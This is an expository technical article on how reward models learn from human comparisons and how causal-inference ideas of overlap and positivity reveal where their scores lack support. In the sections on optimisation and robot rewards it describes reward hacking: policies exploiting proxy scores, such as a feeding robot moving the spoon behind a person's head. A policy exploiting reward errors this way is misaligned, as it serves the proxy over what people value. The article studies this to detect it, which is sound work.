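# Detecting where reward models go beyond the human judgments they were trained on

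## How reward models learn from human comparisons, and the causal question behind them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its scores in place of human judgments, mostly to train or steer a language model, called the policy in this setting. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the standard stages in turning a raw language model into a chat assistant.

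Human judges read a limited sample of responses, but a reward model can score any text. Some scores are based on judgments of similar text, while others depend only on the function that training happened to produce, and a score alone doesn't show which kind it is. Finding the second kind is a version of an old problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a treatment nobody gave. Statisticians in that field have long had to identify where their data can't support an estimate, and much of their method, though not all, applies to reward models.

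### Training on comparisons

Each record in a preference dataset has four entries: a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label for the response that the judge preferred. To turn such labels into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking item i over item j is i's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

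P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number. Training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

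averaged over the dataset. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher, the record costs 0.13. If the two scores tie it costs 0.69, and if the order is wrong by 2 points it costs 2.13, so training pulls hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A poem's score of 4.1 and a piece of code's score of 2.3 therefore don't show that the poem is better, unless something outside the comparisons ties the two scales together. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, gives the same example, in which judges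 compared poems only with poems and code only with code, so a comparison across the two has no grounding.

Even within one prompt, the comparisons must link the responses to determine their scores. If each response is a dot and each judged pair is a line between two dots, the data fix the scores, up to a common shift, provided that the lines connect all the dots, according to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). A chain of comparisons is enough to link two responses. If y beats y″ 73% of the time and y″ beats y′ 88% of the time, the score gaps add up to about 3, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that y beats y′ 95% of the time, although no judge saw that pair. This prediction is only as good as the assumption that one number per response explains everyone's choices.

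Most preference data for language models do not even contain chains. As *ResponseRank* points out, the items are typically unique prompt–response pairs, so comparisons rarely share an item. The network connects them by giving similar texts similar internal states and hence similar scores. This smoothness lets a reward model score responses that were not in its training data. It also keeps the scores finite, because each pair has only a single yes-or-no label and the loss would otherwise keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew without limit. So nearly everything a reward model adds to its data comes from a built-in tendency to score similar texts similarly, and how far to trust that tendency depends on how close the new text is to texts people have judged.

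### Why optimisation leaves the judged region

Developers use the scores in three main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert writes that most implementations as of 2026 subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In evaluation, the reward model replaces human judges in measuring whether a policy has improved.

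The first two uses select text for its high score, which turns up both good responses and responses whose scores are too high by mistake. The comparisons limit such mistakes only near the judged text, and selection can quickly reach beyond it. Suppose that one in a thousand of the policy's responses is of some odd kind. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons, with two responses each, then contains about two of them. If the reward model scores that kind above everything else, best-of-1,000 sampling returns one 63% of the time.

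*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against a proxy reward model affects the score from the model it was trained to imitate. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants, so the peak is at d = α/(2β).

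Gao and colleagues expect that the β term comes mainly from samples leaving the distribution on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure the distance from the training data directly. They support it by arguing that well-behaved random noise in the proxy, independent of quality, would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the pattern in several methods: RLHF, selection among samples, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

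A recent theoretical result puts a ceiling on what the comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A comparison then carries no information about any response outside it, and a response that nobody compared keeps the average as its expected quality. M comparisons touch at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p suits any given prompt, and so a policy with KL budget K can gain at most

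s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Past K ≈ log(pM), further optimisation has no more judgments to use. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the best achievable gain tracked √log M closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99) as M went from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, the amount of data grew 500-fold while √log M grew by 40%. The independence assumption is too pessimistic, however, because it mostly rules out generalisation across texts. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so every gain on them came from such generalisation.

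A score without human judgments behind it is not necessarily wrong, and even a wrong score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, but the proxy still ranks every response correctly, so no amount of selection does harm. The preference data cannot show whether the error is large on responses that nobody has judged.

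### The causal vocabulary, in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to use its records to find out whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes. The drug is the treatment. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without. Nobody can both take and not take the drug, so the records show only one of these outcomes, and the other is the counterfactual. *Active & Passive Causal Inference* (Im and Cho, 2023) calls the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. The estimand is the quantity the hospital wants to estimate. It might be the drug's average effect across all patients or its average effect among only those who took it, and these can differ.

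Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not can be misleading. In Im and Cho's example, richer patients get medication more easily and also receive better care in general, so they would have done better even without the drug. Wealth is therefore a confounder. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded features, whether a patient received the drug is independent of their potential outcomes. We cannot confirm this assumption from the records, because they may omit an important confounder.

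The propensity score is the probability that a patient with given features received the drug. If 100 of 200 patients in their fifties took it, their score is 0.5. If two of 100 patients over 85 took it, their score is 0.02. Patients with kidney failure never took it, because the guidelines forbid it, so their score is 0. Overlap, also called positivity, requires a score strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of patient the estimand covers. The patients over 85 are a practical violation, since they could have received the drug but so few did that two people have to represent all 100. More records would help with this. They wouldn't help with kidney failure, which is a structural violation. This hospital never gives those patients the drug, so any estimate of its effect on them has to come from a model.

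The model's figure may still be right. Im and Cho consider it much harder to extend a curve past the last data point than to fill a gap that has data on both sides. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers the two usual responses. One is to model the missing outcomes anyway. The other, called trimming, is to drop the patients without overlap and answer a narrower question.

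### From patients to texts

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to reward models. The text a judge sees is the treatment, and the label is the outcome.

| Term | Hospital | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug or no drug | The prompt and two responses shown to a judge |
| Outcome | Stroke or no stroke | The label |
| Counterfactual | The result of the option not taken | The label for a comparison the judge never saw |
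| Propensity | Chance of receiving the drug | Chance that this prompt and pair came up for judgment |
| Confounder | Wealth | The judge's expertise or aims, if these also shape the prompts |
| Estimand | Average effect across all patients | For example, a policy's average win rate over all its traffic |

Write L(x; y, y′) for the label that a judge would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, and capital letters for what the judge did see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make three assumptions:

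- Consistency: the recorded label is the judge's potential outcome for the texts shown, L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′), so which texts a judge received has no bearing on what that judge would prefer.
- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for every prompt and every pair of responses.

Together, these three assumptions give E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]. Unconfoundedness lets us replace the average over all judges with the average over those who saw the pair, consistency lets us use their recorded labels in place of hypothetical ones, and positivity ensures that there are such judges. The share of these judges who picked y therefore estimates the share of all judges who would pick it. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts this share into a reward gap. For example, if 73% chose y, then r(x,y) − r(x,y′) is about 1.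 The absolute rewards are still undetermined.

Ordinary data collection can violate all three assumptions. If judges favour whichever response appears on the left, swapping the positions of the same pair creates a different treatment. If the labelling instructions change halfway, the two halves of the data record different outcomes. Unconfoundedness is doubtful whenever people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these judgments may learn to score jargon in medical answers highly for everyone. One remedy is to record who the judge is and condition on it, but then overlap must hold within each group of judges. This is harder to satisfy, since laypeople, for example, may never have judged a niche medical answer.

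Recasting the propensity as a comparison of two populations helps to find unsupported scores. The labelled population is the distribution of prompts, responses and judges that the comparisons came from. The target population is the distribution of prompts and responses that the reward model will be used on. The propensity score of a case is the probability, given its features, that it came from the labelled population rather than the target population. If equal numbers are drawn from each, a score of 0.02 means there are 49 target cases with those features for every labelled one. A case has support if the labelled population contains comparisons that determine its value without further assumptions.

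### Where the mapping is loose

A drug trial typically compares two treatments, each given to many patients, but in preference data nearly every text is a unique treatment that at most one person has judged. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no dataset covers more than a negligible fraction of the rest.

Positivity is misleading when applied to exact texts. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every string a probability above zero, so almost any response could have been judged, but almost none were. Structural violations are therefore very rare and practical ones are everywhere, so distinguishing between the two is useful only for kinds of text. If the labelling interface cuts off responses at 2,000 words, longer ones are a structural gap. If it allows them but the policy seldom wrote any, the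 gap is practical, and more labelling would close it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make nearly the same distinction, between near-violations of positivity, which unlimited data would fix, and outright failures of identifiability.

The unit of analysis is also awkward, because a reward model scores one response at a time, while the comparison data determine only the difference between two responses' scores. Using the comparisons to judge how good a response is therefore requires a reference response, such as the old policy's answer to the same prompt, and how much support the data provide depends on that choice.

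Because each text is unique, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a limited set of latent features carries everything that affects the reward, and they require positivity over combinations of those features. They note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a reward model can be right even when the assumptions fail. But the approach depends heavily on which features are included. Two proofs can match in topic, length and tone while only one is valid, and if validity is not among the features, a judge's verdict on the first will look like evidence about the second.

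## Telling an unsupported case from an uncertain one

Suppose that a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt equal scores, and so predicts that half of all judges would prefer each one. Quite different evidence could lie behind that prediction:

- Many people judged the pair and split. If 500 of 1,000 judges chose each response, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 47% to 53%. More labels would narrow it, but the next judge's choice would remain a coin toss.
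- Too few people judged the pair. If two of four judges chose each response, the interval runs from 7% to 93%. With 200 of 400 it would run from 45% to 55%.
- Nobody judged this pair or any pair like it. The share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and more labels on other kinds of pair would not narrow the range.

We call these cases split, sparse and unsupported. The uncertainty in a split case comes from real variation among judges, and more labels don't remove it. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Sparse and unsupported cases both involve epistemic uncertainty, which the right data would reduce. A sparse case needs more labels of the same kind, while an unsupported case needs a new kind of comparison.

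A sparse case corresponds to a practical violation of positivity, and an unsupported case to a structural one. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the first a problem of estimability and the second a problem of identifiability. The data alone can't show which has occurred. In their example, a random sample contains 15 people with a certain pair of characteristics, and all 15 took the treatment. Such people may be unable to go without it, or each may have had a 1% chance of going without it, in which case all 15 would be treated 86% of the time. The sample would need about 300 such people to bring that figure down to 5%. Deciding between the two explanations takes outside knowledge, such as treatment guidelines or, for a reward model, the rules for choosing which pairs to label.

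Even a well-measured split can have more than one meaning. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a judge say that two options are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. If a dataset forces a choice, either answer can show up as a share near 50%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related limit for models that give each response a mean reward and a spread. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so pairwise labels can't determine the two separately. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons also can't separate how much judges value a response from how closely they pay attention and what they choose by default. A larger reward model or more labels of the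 same kind would not help. In all these examples, people judged the pair and the labels determine what share of them chose each response, but not why, whereas in an unsupported case the share is unknown too.

### An unmeasured direction in two features

A comparison can lack support even when thousands of labels involve all of its features. Suppose the reward is w1 × politeness + w2 × correctness, where politeness is 1 for a polite response and 0 for a rude one, and correctness is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Every comparison in the dataset sets a polite, correct answer against a rude, wrong one, and 88% of judges prefer the former. That share corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the labels establish only the sum of the weights, w1 + w2 = 2.

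The scores of a polite but wrong answer (1,0) and a rude, wrong one differ by w1, which could have any value. If the weights are (1,1), the polite answer wins 73% of the time. If they are (3,−1), it wins 95% of the time, and if they are (−1,3), only 27%. All three pairs of weights predict 88% for the comparison that people judged.

Training nevertheless returns a single answer. A common form of regularisation adds a small penalty proportional to w1² + w2², which discourages large weights. This sum is 2 for the weights (1,1) and 10 for (3,−1). Of all the pairs of weights that add up to 2, (1,1) has the smallest penalty, so a lightly regularised model learns weights close to these and predicts about 73%. That prediction comes from the penalty, and a penalty that treated the two features differently would produce a different one.

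A calculation on the features reveals the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) subtracts one response's features from the other's in each comparison to get a difference d, then averages the products ddᵀ over the dataset to get a matrix M. In the example, d is always (1,1), so M is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. If the weights change by v, then vᵀMv is the average squared change in the score gaps across the dataset. For v = (1,1) it is 4. For v = (1,−1) it is 0, because raising the weight on politeness and lowering the weight on correctness equally leaves every gap unchanged, so the data provide no evidence about changes in that direction.

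Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But they measure an error e as √(eᵀMe), which ignores error in directions the comparisons don't measure. For example, if the comparisons measure only the sum of two weights and the true weights are (1,1), fitted weights of (6,−4) count as having no error. They also give a problem with four possible responses where always picking the response with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however many labels there are.

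A Bayesian model shows which comparisons the labels inform. It starts with a prior, the distribution of plausible weights before any data, and narrows that distribution as labels arrive. Here each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of the score gap as labels of the original kind accumulate. It also gives the share the model predicts once its estimate of w1 + w2 has converged to 2.

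| Comparison | Predicted share for the polite answer | No labels | 100 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, correct against rude, wrong | 88% | 1.41 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Polite, wrong against rude, wrong | 73% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Polite, wrong against rude, correct | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The 0.71 follows from writing w1 as half of (w1 + w2) plus half of (w1 − w2). The labels determine the sum but don't affect the difference, which keeps its prior variance of 2. Half of the difference therefore has variance 1/2, which gives w1 a standard deviation of 0.71. A 95% interval for the score gap then runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, so the polite answer's chance of winning could be anywhere from 40% to 92%.

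The comparison between a polite, wrong answer and a rude, correct one depends entirely on the unmeasured direction, so its standard deviation is unchanged even after 10,000 labels. The predicted share of judges preferring each answer is 50%, the same as if judges had split evenly, although no judge compared answers like these.

The remedy takes few labels if someone knows which comparisons are missing. About 30 labels comparing polite, wrong answers with rude, wrong ones would halve the 0.71, but another 10,000 of the original kind would not change it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn rewards from human feedback on their behaviour. Even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Feedback from an environment that works differently can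 remove some of that ambiguity because it compares behaviours whose features differ in new directions.

### When an uncertainty estimate reveals the gap

In this example, the Bayesian model's standard deviation is high enough to flag the unsupported comparison, but its floor depends on the prior. If each weight had a prior standard deviation of 3, the floor would be 2.1 instead of 0.71. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, it would be 0.07, and the unsupported comparison would look well determined. The useful sign of an unsupported comparison is that its standard deviation stops falling as labels accumulate.

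Another common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. This can fail completely here because the regularised loss has a single lowest point, so copies that differ only in their random starting weights all end at w1 = w2 = 1 and agree on 73%. Training each copy on a different random resample of 10,000 labels hardly helps. The sum w1 + w2 then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the two weights are still equal in every copy, so w1 varies by only half as much.

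Without regularisation, the same ensemble would reveal the gap. Every feature difference points along (1,1), so each training step moves the weights in that direction and w1 − w2 keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, w1 varies across the copies with a standard deviation of 0.71, as in the Bayesian model. The random starting weights replace the prior here, so copies that all started from the same weights would agree again.

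Zhu and colleagues also suggest a measure that doesn't depend on how copies of a model happen to differ. For a comparison with feature difference d, they compute

√(dᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹d),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that makes the inverse exist. In the example, with λ = 0.01, the measure is 1.0 for the comparison that people judged, 7.1 for polite, wrong against rude, wrong, and 14.1 for polite, wrong against rude, correct. Zhu and colleagues propose it for choosing which pairs to label next. It needs only the features of the chosen pairs, so a developer could compute it before any judge starts work.

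None of these methods can reveal a gap in a feature that the model lacks. Suppose the model recorded only politeness. The same 10,000 labels would give politeness a weight of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the model would predict that a polite, wrong answer beats a rude, wrong one 88% of the time. M would be a single number, 1, with no unmeasured direction. The prediction's error bar would be smaller than before, even though the labels supported the prediction no better. This is a serious limitation for neural reward models, because Zhu and colleagues assume fixed, known features, whereas training a neural network usually changes its features.

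A more flexible model doesn't solve this either. Zivich and colleagues consider fitting a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to the sample with 15 treated people. If each end branch of a tree must hold at least 10 people, the forest's estimated probabilities of treatment are close to those of a simple logistic regression, which hides the gap. With the same data and a minimum of five, the forest can return a probability of zero, which reveals the gap.

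### Ford's condition and the comparison graph

The matrix M also explains why, as noted earlier, the comparisons must link all the responses to determine their scores. Zhu and colleagues show that when each response has its own feature, M describes the graph of comparisons, and that if this graph is connected, the only unmeasured direction is adding the same amount to every score.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition for unique, finite maximum-likelihood scores to exist. Suppose a graph has an arrow from response i to response j whenever at least one judge preferred i to j. Once a constraint rules out adding the same constant to every score, such scores exist if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. This condition is often associated with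 Lester Ford's 1957 paper, but Ford proved something stricter.

The two conditions correspond closely to sparse and unsupported cases. Suppose response A beat response B in all five of their comparisons, and nothing else links the two. A line connects them, but the arrows run only one way, so the fit keeps improving as the score gap grows towards infinity. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the result as estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. More labels would probably fix this. If 88% of judges prefer A, five wins out of five happen 53% of the time, but 50 out of 50 happen only 0.2% of the time. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, note that for a fixed set of items, ordinary connectedness is enough for the estimates to converge on the true scores as the number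 of comparisons on every line grows. If no chain of comparisons links A and B, more labels on the existing pairs can't determine the gap between them.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition depends on the results of the comparisons, so developers can check it only once they have those results. They can check ordinary connectedness in advance because it depends only on which pairs they chose.

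Connected graphs can still have weak links. Han and colleagues measure how weakly two responses are linked by the effective resistance between them, a quantity from electrical circuits, treating each comparison as a wire with a resistance of 1. If judges compared two responses directly 100 times, the wires run in parallel and the resistance is 1/100. If the two are linked only through a third response, which judges compared four times with each, the resistance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The main term in their error bound for a score gap grows with the square root of the resistance, so it is about seven times larger for the weakly linked pair. If no chain of comparisons links two responses, the resistance between them is infinite.

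Giving each model a separate score works well for ranking language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public chatbot arena in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In reward-model data, comparisons rarely share a response, so 100,000 responses form a graph of about 50,000 disconnected pairs, and Ford's condition cannot hold.

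Reward models get around this by predicting scores from features, which turns the problem into a logistic regression on feature differences. Two responses that no chain of comparisons links can then still differ along feature directions that other comparisons have measured. Whether the data support a reward model's prediction therefore depends on which feature differences the comparisons cover.

### Causal confusion in robot rewards

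Researchers saw the consequences of such gaps in simulated robots before studying them in language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They generated the labels from a known true reward, so they could check what the models had learned. On unseen pairs from the same distribution, the models agreed with the labels 97%, 98% and 93% of the time, respectively. Yet policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards.

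In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. There, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth rises and falls with the distance between them. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference, which keeps decreasing past zero as the spoon passes behind the head. So the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Its average learned reward was 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people properly.

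Causal confusion means relying on a feature that only accompanies what people value. It doesn't always require a complete gap in the training data. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was only slightly correlated with the true reward, but the policy learned to spin the arm at speeds absent from the training data. Removing irrelevant features such as joint velocity greatly improved that policy. It did not help in the feeding task, where a relevant feature, the spoon's position, caused the problem.

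When Tien and colleagues simulated judges who sometimes chose at random in close cases, test accuracy stayed at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies performed far worse. So label noise and missing coverage can reinforce each other, even though they are different problems.

### Two experiments on language reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of coverage more directly by controlling which combinations of factors appeared in the training data. Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses are scored from 0 to 5 on qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and derived the preference labels from it. The reward models received the texts and labels but not the two scores.

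The four training sets each had 15,000 comparisons but differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested each model on unseen pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on shifted pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

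| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the factors conflict (estimate) | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy on pairs with the training correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on shifted pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The estimates of conflicting pairs come from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed scores, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about 2,100 of the 15,000 pairs would conflict and could be used to tell which factor matters more. They accordingly describe the experiment as one of limited overlap, not a strict violation of positivity, which means the shifted pairs are sparse rather than unsupported.

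Poor coverage explains only part of the lost accuracy. Accuracy is already 4.8 points lower on shifted pairs at a correlation of zero, probably because a higher score on one factor partly cancels a lower score on the other and leaves the two responses closer in reward. The gap is 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9, so about half of it appeared as overlap shrank. The same loss can occur in ordinary data, since the two factors have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

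The second experiment removed some combinations of objective and prompt type entirely. The HH-RLHF dataset has two parts with different prompts, one containing comparisons judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for both objectives on every pair. They built training sets of 30,000 examples in which the objective matched the prompt type in 50% to 100% of cases. At 100%, no example showed how a judge concerned with helpfulness would rate responses to a prompt from the harmlessness part, or the reverse.

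They compared three architectures. The base model received the objective as an extra input. The multihead model computed one shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate scoring layer for each objective. The adversarial model added a second network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training adjusted the representation to make this prediction fail.

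| Architecture | Mismatched pairs, 50% matching in training | Mismatched pairs, 90% matching | Mismatched pairs, 100% matching | Matched pairs, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Multihead | 62.9% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial | 63.7% | 58.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarial design did best when 10% of the training examples, or 3,000, were mismatched, but worst when none were. It seems to have made better use of scarce mismatched examples, but not to have made up for a complete lack of them.

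The synthetic labels limit what we can learn about human judges from the scores on mismatched pairs. On matched pairs, the multihead and adversarial models scored 66.0% and 66.3% when trained with 50% matching, and higher with 100% matching. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would therefore have preferred the models trained without any mismatched pairs.

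## Choosing the populations and features to compare

Before measuring overlap, a developer has to choose two populations to compare and the features used to describe them. A poor choice of either can make the developer miss a real gap or see one that doesn't exist.

The labelled population should contain only comparisons that people made, which can be far fewer than the reward model was trained on. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of annotated comparisons. The rest were produced in-house. In some of those, the answer labelled worse came from a stronger language model responding to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the answer labelled better came from a weaker model. Such pairs may improve the reward model, but their labels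 come from how the researchers built them, so they are not evidence of human preference.

The target population depends on how the developer will use the scores. In reinforcement learning, it is the current policy's responses, which change during training, so a sample taken beforehand no longer represents them by the end. In best-of-n sampling, it is the responses selected from the candidates. A kind of response that is rare among the candidates can still be selected often, so a sample of ordinary candidates might contain few examples of it.

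### Prompts, responses and contrasts

Prompts are the easiest part to control. For RLHF, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They report that prompts unlike that data often made training unstable or made it collapse, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They also left out maths and competitive programming prompts, where later training stages could check answers with rules or by running code. In early experiments, keeping the maths prompts lowered the policy's result on AIME25, a competition-maths benchmark, by 2%.

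Responses can be unfamiliar to the reward model even when the prompts are familiar, because the policy writes new text throughout training. Nvidia's recipe also had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Some responses reached the length limit before the policy had finished reasoning. They usually scored low because the reward model had never been trained on unfinished reasoning, and this usefully discouraged long-winded answers. But no judge had compared such responses, so the data didn't guarantee that scoring errors would be helpful.

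Both responses in a pair can also resemble ones the judges saw, even if the judges never compared that kind of pair. Suppose judges labelled 4,000 pairs in two equal rounds. In one round they compared short, accurate answers with short, inaccurate ones, and in the other they compared long, accurate answers with long, inaccurate ones. The policy now writes two answers to each prompt, and each is equally likely to be any of these four kinds. If the developer checks responses one at a time, the labelled responses and the policy's responses overlap perfectly. Each kind makes up a quarter of both populations, so every propensity score is 0.5.

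However, half of the policy's pairs contain one short answer and one long one, and no judge compared any such pair. These pairs have a propensity score of 0. The labels show how much judges value accuracy but not how much they value length, so the developer can't tell from them whether a short, accurate answer beats a long, inaccurate one. To find this gap, the developer has to treat the prompt and both responses as one case.

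### Which judges, and what they could tell

The developer also has to say whose preferences the estimand covers before checking overlap within that group. Suppose laypeople made 980 comparisons of legal answers and lawyers made 20. A 95% interval for the share of laypeople who prefer one kind of answer would extend at most about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, but for lawyers it could extend 22 points. The same applies when judges have different objectives, as in the HH-RLHF experiment.

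Even with enough labels from the right group, the results can mislead if the judges couldn't tell which response was better. Suppose 1,000 people compare a valid proof with one that contains a subtle error. If a tenth of them find the error and the rest guess, 55% choose the valid proof, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2. If the rest instead choose the better-presented proof, and that is the flawed one, only 10% choose the valid proof. Both 95% intervals are narrow (52–58% and 8–12%), and a coverage check would not detect the problem.

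Whether the labels leave a gap depends on what the developer wants to estimate. They are sufficient for predicting what a typical judge would choose. But only labels from the competent tenth of judges are evidence of which proof is valid, and without those judges there would be no such evidence, however many labels the pair had. A pair like this looks split, but it is unsupported for judging validity.

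Developers can check judges by mixing in pairs for which they already know the answer. This is better than relying on agreement among judges, since 90% of them agree on the flawed proof in the second version of the example. If judges pick the valid proof in 208 of 400 known pairs, the interval for their accuracy runs from 47% to 57%, and the developer should not count their labels on similar pairs as evidence about validity. Nvidia's maths prompts may have been such a case, since they seem to have been in the preference data, yet the researchers still trusted rule-based checks more than the reward model.

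Filtering can cause the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues removed the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated about equal, which left 36,000 of the 40,000 pairs. A coverage check on the filtered data could wrongly show that nobody had judged a kind of pair, when annotators had judged it and rated the responses about equal.

### From exact texts to latent features

Two texts are almost never identical, so exact texts rarely overlap between populations. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider how writing a polite rather than a rude email affects how quickly people reply. An analyst might want to adjust for the rest of the email, such as its topic. But the full text also determines whether the email is polite, so adjusting for the full text makes every propensity score 0 or 1. Comparing labelled and target responses word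 for word also pushes the propensity scores to 0 or 1.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore state their conditions in terms of features. Let z_X be the features of prompt x, such as its topic or task. Let z_T and z′_T be the features of responses y and y′ in the context of that prompt, such as correctness and length. They assume:

- Latent sufficiency: the reward of a response depends only on z_X and the response's own features.
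- Latent positivity: 0 < P(Z_X = z_X, Z_T = z_T, Z′_T = z′_T) < 1 for every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses.

Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions give E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z_X, z_T, z′_T]. A label on one pair of texts is then evidence about every pair with the same features. Latent positivity must hold for the prompt and both responses jointly, so it would fail in the example with short and long answers.

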